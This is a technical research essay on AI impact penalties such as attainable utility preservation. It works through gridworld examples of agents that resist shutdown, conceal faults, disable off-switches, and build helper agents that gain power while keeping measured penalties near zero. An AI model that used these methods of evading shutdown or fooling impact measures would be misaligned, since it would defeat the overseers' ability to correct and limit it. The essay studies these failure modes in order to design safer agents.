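A bigger difficulty is that an auxiliary set is only a sample of the goals anyone might care about. The dissertation gives the same sampling guarantee for POWER and for the AUP penalty. If a designer draws $n$ rewards between 0 and 1 from $\mathcal{D}$ and rescales the optimal values to the same range, the chance that the sample average misses the true one by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

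$$2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

By this formula, the designer needs 738 rewards to be 95% sure of an error below 0.05. With the 30 rewards in *Conservative Agency*, the designer can be 95% sure only that the error is below about 0.25. These are worst-case figures, and the actual errors are probably much smaller. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the environment, but with uniform rewards, the penalty for breaking a vase nearly vanishes in a large world, so an error of 0.05 would be much larger than the penalty.

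The guarantee also covers only one action in one state, chosen before the designer draws the rewards. An agent that searches for actions with low penalties will tend to find ones where the sample happens to understate the change. Covering every action in every state at once requires more rewards, but the number grows only logarithmically with the number of state-action pairs.

The inequality $|G| \le P$ is true of any list of numbers, so it still holds with a learned Q-function, but the measured penalty then bounds the change in the estimated mean. If each estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value, the true mean can change by at most the measured penalty plus $2\varepsilon$. Nobody has such an error bound for the SafeLife network, so its penalty could be near zero even when the agent's actual ability changes a great deal.

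### Ignoring gains is equivalent to rewarding them

A decrease-only penalty counts only the auxiliary Q-values that fall. For a single change $x$, the loss is $\max(-x, 0) = (|x| - x)/2$, which is $|x|$ for a loss and 0 for a gain. Averaging over the auxiliary set gives the decrease-only penalty $D$:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(-x_i, 0) = \frac{P - G}{2}$$

This is elementary algebra, not a theorem from one of the papers. An agent with task reward $R$ and penalty weight $\lambda$ then maximizes

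$$R - \lambda D = R - \frac{\lambda}{2}P + \frac{\lambda}{2}G$$

Subtracting a decrease-only penalty is the same as subtracting half the absolute-change penalty and adding half the gain in mean attainable value. In the value-difference form of Krakovna and colleagues, the choice of the function $f$ therefore determines both which changes count and whether the objective contains a term that favors more ability.

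This bonus can at most cancel the penalty, since $G$ is never larger than $P$. An action that only increases abilities therefore has a net penalty of zero, and even a tiny task benefit is enough to make the agent take it.

The weights on the two terms need not be equal. An objective $R - \alpha P + \beta G$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at least 0, covers several designs:

| Weights | Objective | Effect of an action that only increases abilities |
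|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0$, $\alpha > 0$ | Absolute-change penalty | Costs the agent reward |
| $\beta = \alpha > 0$ | Decrease-only penalty with $\lambda = 2\alpha$ | No effect |
| $\beta > \alpha$ | Bonus larger than the penalty | Earns the agent reward |
| $\alpha = 0$, $\beta > 0$ | Bonus for mean attainable value alone | Earns the agent reward |

All of these designs use the same Q-functions. Changing only the weights turns a design that penalizes gains into one that rewards them, with no further learning about the environment.

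### Four actions compared

An agent must choose one of four actions in a world with four end states. Only these end states count, and distance doesn't matter, so each has a reachability of 1 or 0. The no-op keeps states 1 and 2 reachable. "Break" leaves only state 1 reachable, "acquire" makes all four reachable, and "swap" replaces states 1 and 2 with 3 and 4. The actions are available for only one step. Otherwise, the agent could do nothing now and acquire later, so states 3 and 4 would still be reachable after the no-op.

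| Action | Reachable end states | Mean reachability | Decrease-only penalty | Absolute-change penalty | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Break | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1/2 |
| Acquire | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 4/5 |
| Swap | 3, 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2/3 |

The POWER column assumes a very patient agent and independent uniform rewards for the end states, so an agent that can reach $k$ of them has a POWER of $k/(k+1)$.

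An agent that maximizes POWER or mean reachability will choose to acquire. With no task reward, the no-op is the only best action under the absolute-change penalty, but it ties with acquiring under the decrease-only penalty. The tie follows from the identity because acquiring has $P = 0.5$ and $G = 0.5$, so half the absolute penalty and half the gain are both 0.25 and cancel.

Swapping results in the same mean reachability and POWER as the no-op, even though the agent loses access to everything it could reach before. Both penalties are higher for swapping than for any other action. The swap is a disaster for someone who needs state 1 or 2, so it would be a mistake to replace a side-effect penalty with a rule that only holds POWER constant.

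Task reward changes which action the agent chooses. If acquiring earns slightly more than doing nothing, an agent with the decrease-only penalty acquires. An agent with the absolute-change penalty acquires only if the extra task reward exceeds $0.5\lambda$. Suppose instead that doing nothing earns no reward and the other three actions all complete the task equally well. If the task reward is large enough, the decrease-only agent acquires, while the absolute-change agent breaks something, because the penalty for breaking is half the penalty for acquiring. In this example, penalizing gains makes damage the lowest-penalty way to complete the task.

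This result depends on the auxiliary rewards. In place of reachabilities, use uniform random rewards for the end states, and let each attainable value be the best reward the agent can still reach. Averaged over many draws, the absolute-change penalties are then

$$\text{break: } \tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.17, \qquad \text{acquire: } \tfrac{4}{5}-\tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.13, \qquad \text{swap: } \tfrac{4}{15} \approx 0.27$$

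With this kind of reward, even an absolute-change penalty discourages the agent slightly less from doubling its options than from halving them. Two extra options rarely improve much on the best of the first two, whereas losing one of two options often means losing the better one.

### Bounds for reversible moves

The bound on optimal values that Turner and colleagues proved in their SafeLife paper has a counterpart for POWER, which Turner and colleagues prove in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. If two states $s$ and $s'$ can each surely reach the other in one step, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two bounds are

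$$\big|V^*_R(s) - V^*_R(s')\big| \le 1, \qquad \big|\text{POWER}(s) - \text{POWER}(s')\big| \le 1-\gamma$$

The proofs use the same idea. An agent at $s$ can always go to $s'$ in one step and continue from there, so even if it earns nothing during that step, $V^*_R(s) \ge \gamma V^*_R(s')$. Since no value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, $V^*_R(s)$ is at most 1 below $V^*_R(s')$. The same argument applies to POWER, but POWER is at most 1, so one step of delay lowers it by at most $1-\gamma$.

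The dock and the aisle are one step apart in both directions. For the dock reward, their values are 10 and 9, which is the largest difference the bound allows. Their POWER differs by 0.045, less than half the permitted 0.1.

Multiplying the bound on values by $1-\gamma$ gives the same number as the bound on POWER, so neither is tighter on the same scale. But the bound on values holds for each reward separately, so it also limits the mean absolute change and therefore the penalty. The dissertation explicitly concludes that if the outcomes of an action and of the no-op can reach each other with certainty in one step, their attainable utility distance is at most 1 for any auxiliary set with rewards between 0 and 1. The bound on POWER limits only an average, which can stay the same under swapping while the penalty is large.

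The direct bound on POWER is still useful, because deriving one from the bound on values gives a weaker result. That derivation requires allowing for a difference of up to 1 in the values and another of up to 1 in the current rewards, which gives a bound of $2(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this is 0.22, more than twice the direct bound.

For states up to $k$ steps apart, repeating the argument for POWER $k$ times gives a bound of $1-\gamma^k$ on the difference in POWER, which again matches the rescaled bound on values. As the agent becomes more patient (as $\gamma$ approaches 1), this bound shrinks toward 0 for any fixed $k$. The bound on the unscaled values rises toward $k$, so an AUP penalty without a scale term may still penalize a patient agent for moving around. That penalty is small only relative to the largest possible penalty, which grows as $1/(1-\gamma)$.

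Only half of each proof requires that the agent be able to return from $s'$ to $s$. An agent at $s$ that can reach $s'$ already has most of the value of $s'$, even if it could never return. If doing nothing leaves the environment unchanged and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a single action can raise an auxiliary Q-value by at most $\gamma$ compared with the no-op, but can lower it by as much as $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the limits are 0.9 for a gain and 9 for a loss. Turning into the aisle raised the robot's Q-value for stamping by 0.729, and wrecking the press lowered it by 6.561. In such an environment, even a penalty that treats gains and losses alike can therefore be much larger for an action that destroys an ability than for one that adds to it.

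## Gains, losses and the off-switch

The tighter limit on gains applies only if doing nothing leaves the environment unchanged. When doing nothing leads to shutdown, an agent that disables its off-switch keeps everything it would have lost. All of that counts as a gain compared with doing nothing, so a penalty that ignores gains does not discourage the agent from disabling the switch.

### Staying on raises almost every value

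Suppose someone is about to switch off the factory robot at the dock. It will be off from the next step onward unless it uses this step to disable the switch. It collects no reward while off. Take the same auxiliary rewards as before, for standing at the dock and for operating the press, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The no-op has Q-values of 1 and 0, because the robot gets one last step at the dock. Disabling the switch has Q-values of 10 and 6.561. If nobody plans to switch the robot off and it shuts itself down, the two values fall by as much as disabling the switch raises them here.

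| Action | What doing nothing leads to | Absolute-change penalty | Decrease-only penalty | Increase-only penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch | Shutdown | 7.78 | 0 | 7.78 |
| Shut itself down | Staying on | 7.78 | 7.78 | 0 |
| Wreck the press | Staying on | 3.73 | 3.73 | 0 |

Disabling the switch only raises values, so the decrease-only penalty, $(P-G)/2$, is zero. An increase-only penalty, $(P+G)/2$, discourages disabling the switch, but it ignores losses and so allows the robot to wreck the press.

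Other auxiliary rewards would give much the same result, because an agent can pursue almost any goal better when it is on. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) uses the example of a machine that has to fetch coffee. The machine fails if someone switches it off first, so disabling the switch becomes a subgoal. The paper discusses the unusual remedy of making shutdown the AI's main goal. Used as an auxiliary reward, that goal would be one of the few whose value falls when the agent disables its switch.

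### Results in the Correction gridworld

In the Correction gridworld, the agent disables an off-switch by touching it. If it doesn't do this within two steps, the episode ends before it can reach the goal. The best outcome is therefore for the agent to leave the switch alone and not finish the task. Turner introduced Correction as Survival Incentive in his 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, and the later write-up *penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation* calls it Survival.

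| Agent | Correction |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail |
| Model-free AUP | Fail |
| AUP with planning | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass |
| AUP, decrease-only | Fail |
| Relative reachability | Fail |

AUP with planning was the only agent to pass all five gridworlds. Its decrease-only version failed only the off-switch gridworld, so the case for penalizing gains depends entirely on that test. Turner and colleagues explain that decrease-only AUP and relative reachability failed it because avoiding shutdown doesn't lower any auxiliary Q-value.

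An agent that never moves would also pass Correction. But AUP with planning completed its tasks in the other gridworlds with the same $\lambda$ of 0.67, so it didn't pass Correction simply because the penalty was too large.

### A delayed shutdown escapes a one-step comparison

Model-free AUP penalizes gains and still disabled the switch. To explain this, Turner and colleagues consider a single auxiliary reward that pays 1 for every step the agent is on. The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, and otherwise it shuts down. For the first of these steps, they give the Q-values as

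$$Q(s_1, \text{disable}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad Q(s_1, \varnothing) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

At the experiments' discount factor of 0.996, these values are 250 and 249, so the penalty for disabling the switch is only 1. The no-op has such a high value because a Q-function assumes optimal behavior from the next step onward, and an agent pursuing the auxiliary reward would wait one step and then disable the switch.

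Under the paper's own definition of the reward, the penalty should be even smaller. The agent is still on while it waits, so it receives 1 for that step either way. Both Q-values are then 250, and the penalty is zero. The comparison reflects the shutdown only on the second step, when a no-op is worth 1 and disabling the switch is worth 250, but the agent may have already disabled it by then.

Inaction rollouts solve this problem. In one rollout, the agent disables the switch and then does nothing, so it stays on, with a value of 250. In the other, it does nothing throughout and is shut down, with a value of 0. The penalty is now 250.

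At the default $\lambda$, this difference changes the agent's choice. Under the one-step comparison, disabling the switch adds almost nothing to the usual penalty for finishing, so the whole plan still earns about 0.33. With rollouts, disabling the switch adds about 0.67 to the penalty if the scale term keeps its one-step value, so the plan earns about −0.34 and the agent accepts shutdown. By this arithmetic, it would disable the switch again at any $\lambda$ below about 0.5. *Towards a New Impact Measure* has a theorem of the same form, in which the scaled penalty deters an agent from avoiding shutdown when it exceeds the task utility the agent would gain by staying on.

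Starting-state AUP also used rollouts, but it compared their results with the agent's values at the start. Those values were high because the agent could still avoid shutdown, and disabling the switch kept them high. Accepting shutdown would have reduced them to zero, which counts as a loss relative to this baseline.

A rollout helps only if it extends past the shutdown and the agent's model predicts the shutdown. The nine-step rollouts in *Conservative Agency* covered a shutdown after two steps. If the owner plans to switch a robot off tomorrow, the robot has to simulate a day of inaction. The SafeLife agents used the one-step comparison that failed Correction, so their good results with green cells don't show that they would accept shutdown.

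The problem is worse with more capable agents. One reader of Turner's 2018 post imagined an agent that could seize control from people at any time. Its attainable values after a no-op are already high because it could seize control on the next step, so seizing control now barely changes them. The post's original formula already partly addressed this by using the larger of two penalties, one calculated right after the action and the other after a long period of inaction.

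### Krakovna and colleagues' own test

Turner predicted in 2018 that relative reachability would fail this gridworld. In the discussion of his post, Victoria Krakovna said she expected a version that also counted gains to pass. Krakovna and colleagues later tested both versions, along with AUP and unreachability.

| Penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Pass | Pass |
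| Relative reachability, decrease-only | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability, absolute-change | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, decrease-only | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, absolute-change | Pass | Pass |

With the inaction baseline, the result depended on how the penalty treated gains, not on whether it measured reachability or attainable utility. This supports Turner and colleagues' view that their advantage over relative reachability came from design choices. The failures are stronger evidence than the passes because the researchers again kept the best of eight penalty weights. None of the eight stopped the decrease-only agents from disabling the switch, whereas a pass could simply mean that one weight was high enough to keep the agent from doing anything.

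Unreachability probably passed because it measures whether the agent can still reach the baseline state. Here that state is shutdown, which an agent without a working switch can't reach.

The starting-state results differ from Turner and colleagues' result for AUP. Krakovna and colleagues think their agents left the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible. Their starting-state penalties also have no rollouts, so the agent doesn't count the coming shutdown as a loss, and it incurs no more penalties after the episode ends. They have no results for the stepwise baseline, because their method for calculating rollouts assumes a deterministic environment and this gridworld isn't deterministic. The only evidence for that baseline is Turner and colleagues' experiment.

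Krakovna and colleagues add that the difference between the two kinds of penalty disappears in Safe Interruptibility, an older gridworld in which an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. This may be partly because a stuck agent still has some attainable value. With uniform random rewards, it collects 0.5 per step on average, whereas a patient agent that can choose among 19 states collects about 0.95. Avoiding interruption then gains the agent about half as much as avoiding termination. The protection that an absolute-change penalty gives an off-switch therefore depends partly on the value designers assign to being off.

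### The case for and against penalizing gains

Turner and colleagues concede that penalizing gains looks odd, because nobody minds if an agent gets better at the correct task. They answer that people must also be able to correct the agent's reward. A robot that hides in the factory to avoid shutdown keeps all its abilities, but nobody can change its reward.

Turner gave a more general reason in the discussion of his 2018 post. If a penalty lets an agent become more and more capable, the designers have to get everything else about the penalty right, because a very strong optimizer will search for any mistake. He was happy for an AUP agent not to improve itself much. At the time, he wanted to use such agents to answer technical questions about AI safety, which requires much less power than acting in the world.

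Krakovna's main reservation was that this gives up a lot for a working off-switch. An agent that avoids gains may settle for worse solutions than safety requires. Krakovna and colleagues write in their paper that penalizing gains can hinder desirable changes more than penalizing losses does. She also argued that low impact is the wrong goal for advanced AI, because people want it to have a large beneficial impact.

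Her best example is a car that will crash if the agent does nothing. Steering to stay on the road preserves abilities that doing nothing would destroy, so an absolute-change penalty penalizes preventing the crash as it would penalize causing one. If the auxiliary rewards depend on the people beside the road, each additional person in danger raises the penalty for steering, and with enough people at risk, the agent lets the car crash. A decrease-only penalty avoids this because steering lowers none of the auxiliary values.

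Turner replied that the agent could start a self-driving car with a single action and let it handle the whole trip. Krakovna pointed out that this effectively moves the baseline back to the start of the trip, which brings back the older problem of agents interfering with how people react to them. Designers also can't always predict when inaction will become dangerous. Her objection seems right to me for any job where the agent must keep acting to prevent harm.

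Krakovna noted that the off-switch in the Survival Incentive gridworld could be a signal from a supervisor, which the agent should respect, or an obstacle, which it should remove. The agent can't tell which from the gridworld, and the change in attainable value is the same in both cases. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for this distinction. It requires, only in specified circumstances, that agents not prevent shutdown requests, since different behavior may be desirable in others.

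Turner thought agents should not have to make this distinction. If an agent failed to overcome a real obstacle, designers could allow it more impact until it succeeded. Krakovna asked whether that would also make the agent more willing to resist shutdown. In Correction it probably would, since lowering $\lambda$ far enough makes disabling the switch worthwhile again.

She preferred to look first for a technique designed specifically for shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes one that works with any goal and leads the agent neither to prevent nor to cause its shutdown button being pressed. If such a method works, it could handle the switch while a decrease-only penalty handles side effects. This would still not address gains in power unrelated to the switch. Lindner and colleagues doubt that either way of counting changes is enough, because some effects are good and a penalty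 needs some notion of value to distinguish them from bad ones.

### Penalizing only gains

In 2020, Turner proposed a penalty that counts only gains and uses the agent's own task reward $R$ in place of an auxiliary one. He reasoned that cautious behavior often lowers an agent's attainable reward, for example when it uses up a reward that is available only once, and that this shouldn't incur a penalty. With $s'$ as the state after the action and $s''$ as the state after a no-op, the penalty is

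$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s')] - \mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s'')],\; 0\big)}{V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

The denominator is what the agent loses by doing nothing for one step. Turner reported that an agent with this penalty disables the switch in Correction only when $\lambda$ is at most 0.125, compared with 1 for model-free AUP.

However, this improvement is weak evidence about shutdown. If the immediate reward is the same for both actions, the denominator is $\gamma$ times the numerator for an optimal action, so each optimal step toward the goal incurs a penalty of about $\lambda$. The penalty for eight such steps is about $8\lambda$, which equals the task reward of 1 when $\lambda = 0.125$. An agent with a higher $\lambda$ leaves the switch alone because the penalty for completing the task exceeds the reward, and it would also refuse to walk eight steps to a goal in an empty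 room.

Increase-only penalties also don't penalize destruction that leaves the agent with no more power than before. One reader described an assistant meant to keep its owner healthy, whose badly written objective is highest when the owner is dead and can no longer get sick. Killing the owner wouldn't increase the assistant's power and would probably lead others to switch it off. Turner answered that agents usually have a reason to kill people only if it helps them gain power, and that a single death is not the kind of catastrophe he was trying to prevent. He agreed that the agent might still do bad things. An increase-only penalty might therefore limit an agent's power, but it can't replace a side-effect penalty.

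### When an AUP agent would avoid shutdown

AUP penalizes changes in an agent's power, in either direction, relative to what would happen if the agent did nothing. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, the agent incurs no penalty for accepting it but does incur one for avoiding it. Several readers overlooked this baseline and thought that AUP would make agents resist shutdown, because shutdown takes an agent's power to zero. *Towards a New Impact Measure* also covers an agent that doesn't expect a shutdown until it sees a person reach for the switch. The agent then predicts that doing nothing will lead to shutdown, so from that point on the penalty applies to resisting.

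The objection is stronger when the agent's own action would cause the shutdown. Suppose the factory robot finds a fault in itself and predicts that its owner will switch it off if it reports the fault. The no-op is to say nothing, which keeps the robot on. If the shutdown follows immediately, reporting has the same penalty as shutting itself down, which is 7.78 in the earlier table. The decrease-only penalty is also 7.78, while the increase-only penalty is zero.

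Turner saw a benefit in this. If people commit to switching an agent off only when it misbehaves, the agent has a reason to avoid anything they would disapprove of. But he added that it could still do small bad things if it was practically sure nobody would find out. The same incentive therefore also favors concealment. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the usual requirement that agents not cause shutdown requests, because encouraging shutdown may be right when an agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. An absolute-change penalty discourages agents from encouraging shutdown even in that case.

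*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* handles shutdown mostly through objectives ranked above the AUP penalty. The highest-ranked objective rewards the agent for waiting for a person's decision and gives it a negative score for acting first or shutting itself off. The second-ranked objective penalizes any change in the expected probability that the off-switch works. The AUP penalty ranks fourth, so whether the agent accepts shutdown no longer depends on how AUP treats gains.

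The second objective has a smaller version of the same problem, because it also counts changes in both directions. Taken alone, it penalizes repairing a broken switch as much as breaking a working one. In their original 2015 account of corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown, Soares and colleagues wanted agents that tend to repair such safety measures. A decrease-only penalty would work better for this objective, since it would protect a working switch and leave the agent free to fix a broken one.

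## How an agent could gain power at little measured cost

In 2020, Turner summed up the aim of AUP as adding the condition "but don't gain power" to any task. He meant power in the everyday sense, and distinguished this idealized proposal from the formulas that try to compute it. A computable penalty only requires an agent to keep a number low, and a capable agent may find ways to gain power that barely change that number.

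### The idealized proposal

An idealized AUP agent receives its task reward minus a scaled penalty for how much its actions change its power. Turner gives the example of an agent that makes paperclips. Building many factories or copying itself would greatly increase its power, so he expects it to make only modest improvements in production. The penalty depends only on the agent's own abilities, so the agent doesn't need a correct model of everything its actions affect. If it jumbled stars that nobody can ever reach, the physical change would be huge but the penalty would be zero.

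Turner's argument that this prevents disasters relies on his catastrophic convergence conjecture. Under this conjecture, when the best policy for a badly chosen goal is catastrophic, it is usually because taking power from people helps achieve that goal. If so, an agent with no incentive to gain power would have no incentive to cause a catastrophe. Krakovna was not convinced, because a pandemic or an accidental nuclear war doesn't require anyone to take over the world.

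Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that telling an AI to be nice would also solve the problem if someone could define niceness. Turner replied that his proposal does not depend on human values, and Shah conceded that this gives more hope of a formal definition. Turner later clarified that the idealized argument should make people only slightly more optimistic about real implementations for superintelligent agents.

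The most literal formula for "don't gain power" subtracts the change in mean attainable value, $G$, from the task reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* tested this formula with 20 random auxiliary rewards, in the experiment where agents learned the correct reward only later. Unlike AUP, the formula rewards the agent for lowering its average ability, yet the agent behaved exactly as it did under AUP. These gridworlds are probably too simple to distinguish penalties whose formulas differ greatly, so good results in them are weak evidence about more capable agents.

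### From staying on to the agent's own reward

Turner then considered an agent that can compute optimal policies instantly and has a single auxiliary reward of 1 for every step it is switched on. This reward is a better measure of power than it looks, because most ways of gaining power also help an agent stay on. The penalty discourages hoarding resources, escaping an immediate shutdown and taking over the world. He thought it would discourage power gain in all the classic catastrophe scenarios if the comparison covered a week of inaction instead of one step.

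But he also described a way around it. The agent could build a machine that detects when the agent is pursuing the auxiliary reward and then limits the agent to its original chance of staying on. The auxiliary value would never change, but the agent could still gain as much power as it likes for its actual task.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* listed similar tricks in 2018. An agent could arrange events in advance to cancel a later penalty, or delay its impact until after the period that the penalty covers. To prevent this, Turner suggested intent verification, which penalizes any action that doesn't improve the agent's prospects on its task compared with doing nothing. Most of these tricks seem to include at least one step that is useless for the task, which the rule would penalize. However, the rule works only if the designers divide behavior into small enough actions, because a coarse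 action such as "go to the store and buy food" could contain both the useful steps and the trick.

The same post proves that an agent can't improve its prospects on its own goal without changing its prospects on some other goal. The proof covers all computable goals, but a real auxiliary set is finite and may omit the affected one. Even if the set included every goal, the theorem would guarantee only that the penalty is above zero, and it could be too small to deter the agent.

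Turner's 2020 answer was to use the task reward $R$ itself as the auxiliary reward. He reasoned that agents gain power to do better at their own goals, so a penalty on getting better at $R$ should remove the motive. An agent also can't become more able to pursue $R$ while its measured ability to do so stays the same.

Turner then adjusted the formula so that the agent isn't penalized for reward it collects immediately, and he changed the scale term. Suppose an agent's attainable value is 0.94 after a no-op and 0.99 after its best action. Dividing the difference by 0.94 gives only about 0.05, but Turner suspected that an agent would have to take power from people to gain those last few hundredths. He therefore divided by the value the agent loses through one step of inaction. If immediate reward and discounting don't matter, that loss is also 0.05 here, so the scaled penalty is 1. Finally,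 he dropped the penalty for decreases in attainable value, which gives the increase-only formula he tested in Correction.

He thought that if every catastrophic plan had, say, ten times the penalty of any reasonable plan, designers using this formula could safely lower $\lambda$ until the agent did something useful. If a reasonable plan earns $r$ and has a penalty of $p$, the agent adopts it once $\lambda$ falls just below $r/p$. At that point, the weighted penalty of a plan with penalty $10p$ is about $10r$, so the agent prefers that plan only if it earns more than ten times as much. The argument therefore requires a limit on how much a catastrophe can earn. It also requires catastrophic plans to have large measured penalties, and the tricks undermine that assumption.

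Krakovna thought this version sets the task reward and the penalty against each other, so that the agent either does nothing or maximizes its reward, depending on $\lambda$. She added that it can't prevent side effects even in principle. In the factory example, driving straight has a delivery value of 9 and the no-op has 8.1, so the unscaled difference is 0.9. The difference would still be 0.9 if there were no press to wreck. Taking the aisle has a difference of zero, but only because it is slower. If the route through the press were the slow one, the penalty would favor that route.

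Shah couldn't see how an agent could optimize for something without becoming more able to optimize for it, unless the agent cared only about immediate reward. Turner compared the agent to a factory manager whose boss wants many paperclips this month but will fire him if he expands production capacity. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah asked whether repairing a broken machine, switching to better steel or making the staff work longer would count as expanding capacity, and what the rule would mean for curing cancer. Turner called these good questions and conceded that the critics had good arguments against his formula, but he still suspected that a better one existed.

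### A helper that keeps the measurements steady

An agent can also build and program a helper, called a subagent, to gain power in its place. Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Appendix*, illustrates this with a robot whose task is to reach a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The robot receives the auxiliary reward for reaching a red button that only a teleporting robot can get to. If that reward is 1 and the nearest teleporter is $k$ moves away, the auxiliary value is $\gamma^{k+1}$.

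At $\gamma = 0.9$, this value is 0.729 two moves from a teleporter and 0.81 one move away. A robot that starts two moves away is penalized 0.081 for stepping closer and 0.073 for stepping farther away. If the penalty has enough weight, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest teleporter, and never gains the ability to teleport.

Now suppose the robot can build a helper from nearby parts. The robot stays two moves from a teleporter while it works, so its auxiliary value remains 0.729 and building the helper has no penalty. Afterwards the robot does nothing forever. The stepwise baseline then compares a no-op with itself, so the penalty stays zero. The helper walks to the teleporter and teleports to the blue button. Pressing the button is worth $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ if the robot takes 20 steps to walk down the corridor, but $0.9^{8} \approx 0.43$ if it builds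 the helper in 5 steps and the helper needs 3 more.

In most environments, a powerful helper would increase its builder's abilities because the builder could ask it for help. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains how the agent can avoid this. An attainable value is calculated as if the agent will pursue the auxiliary reward from now on, so the agent can program the helper to assist or hinder that pursuit just enough to keep the value at the baseline. The helper has no such restriction when the agent is doing anything else, and the agent never actually pursues an auxiliary reward, so the restriction never applies in practice.

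Suppose, for example, that every auxiliary value is 0.3 after a no-op, and that a powerful agent could raise them all to 0.9.

| Option | Task reward | Agent's attainable value | Absolute-change penalty | Attainable value of agent and helper together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Gain power directly | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Build an obedient helper | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
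| Build a helper with the conditional program | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |

With $\lambda = 2$, the four options are worth 0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 1, so the agent builds the conditional helper. The agent's formal power also hardly changes, because it averages the same attainable values. Both the AUP penalty and formal power therefore fail to capture the influence the agent gains this way.

### Gains slip through and losses do not

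The no-op stops being free under the inaction baseline. The result then depends on whether the penalty counts gains or losses. For one auxiliary reward, let $V_0$ be the baseline value, $V$ the agent's attainable value with the helper programmed as it is, and $V_{\text{pair}}$ the value that the two could attain if both pursued the reward. The pair can do at least as well as the agent, so $V_{\text{pair}} \ge V$ and

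$$\max(V_0 - V_{\text{pair}},\, 0) \le \max(V_0 - V,\, 0), \qquad \max(V - V_0,\, 0) \le \max(V_{\text{pair}} - V_0,\, 0)$$

A penalty that keeps the agent's losses small also keeps the pair's losses small, by the left inequality. The right inequality allows the agent's measured gain to be much smaller than the pair's.

In Armstrong's gridworlds, the helper's design depends on which changes are penalized. Suppose the robot has to give its legs to the helper. The robot can then no longer reach the red button, so a penalty on losses applies unless the helper obeys its orders. Under a penalty on gains, the robot needs a helper that it *can't* command, because if it could shout "go south" and be obeyed, its own attainable value would rise whenever the helper passed the button. An absolute-change penalty requires a mixture of the two designs. Armstrong compares this to keeping little cash in his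 pocket while carrying a bank card that always lets him withdraw more.

This baseline still restricts the helper somewhat, because pressing the red button would raise the robot's auxiliary value. But the rule against being able to press the button has become a much weaker rule against pressing it.

This is a problem for AUP because, in the Correction gridworld, only the penalty on gains kept agents from disabling the off-switch. Armstrong concludes that helpers mostly prevent AUP from limiting power, whereas relative reachability with the inaction baseline still preserves access to states. Krakovna suspected that the stepwise baseline caused the problem and expected AUP with the inaction baseline to avoid it, but the inequalities support this only for losses.

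In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner had claimed that creating a powerful successor would have about as much measured impact as being one. After reading Armstrong's first example, he called the gap between measured and actual power the main open challenge for impact measures.

### Attempts at a repair

To forbid helpers, designers would need to define them. *Tackling the subagent problem* warns that an agent would respond to an imperfect definition by creating a helper that falls just outside it. Armstrong notes that a rolling boulder could do the same job as a simple robot, but nobody can say what a boulder would have done with a different program. The helper could also be a person whom the agent persuades to make the paperclips. Turner answered that the idealized penalty covers this case because the agent becomes more able to get paperclips made, but a computed penalty may not cover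 it.

Armstrong also shows that an agent may not need a helper. If the short route to the blue button passes the red one, the robot can first make itself unable to turn while walking, then walk straight past without becoming more able to press the red button. The penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. Turner basically agreed that this is the underlying problem.

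One reader suggested removing the no-op from the formula and penalizing the attainable values themselves. A helper that matches the no-op's value would then gain the agent nothing. But the reader noted that this would also give the agent a reason to stop nearby people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals, because the formula doesn't distinguish people from helpers.

Turner hoped that his own-reward penalty would solve the problem, since an agent pursuing $R$ seems to have no reason to build a helper that limits its ability to pursue $R$. Armstrong replied with a timing trick that a reader called Ofer had noticed first. Suppose a helper that acts freely is worth 10 from the moment it starts pursuing $R$. If the agent finishes the helper on schedule, the helper restrains the agent for one turn and then starts pursuing $R$. If the agent pauses for one turn, the helper is ready a turn late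 but starts pursuing $R$ at once. Either way, it starts two turns from now. At $\gamma = 0.9$, both options are worth $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$, so finishing the helper incurs no penalty. After that, the agent can do nothing forever without penalty.

Turner concluded that the next weak point in the design was exactly how it measures inaction. He pointed out that earlier objections to AUP had turned out to be solvable design problems, but he took the fact that this one had not yet been solved as slight evidence that it is harder.

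More recent work tries to control what helpers are like instead of measuring the power they add. *Corrigibility Transformation* proves that, under a stated condition, its method makes an agent's goal recursively corrigible, meaning that the agent and every agent descended from it accept updates. The change doesn't reduce performance when nobody requests an update. If this works in practice, people could correct a powerful helper, but the method doesn't limit how powerful the helper becomes.

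### An agent that foresees everything

Shah raised a more basic objection to treating a gain in power as a change in what an agent expects to achieve. An optimal agent in a predictable world never changes its expectations. For an optimal action,

$$V^*_R(s_t) = R(s_t) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s_{t+1})\big]$$

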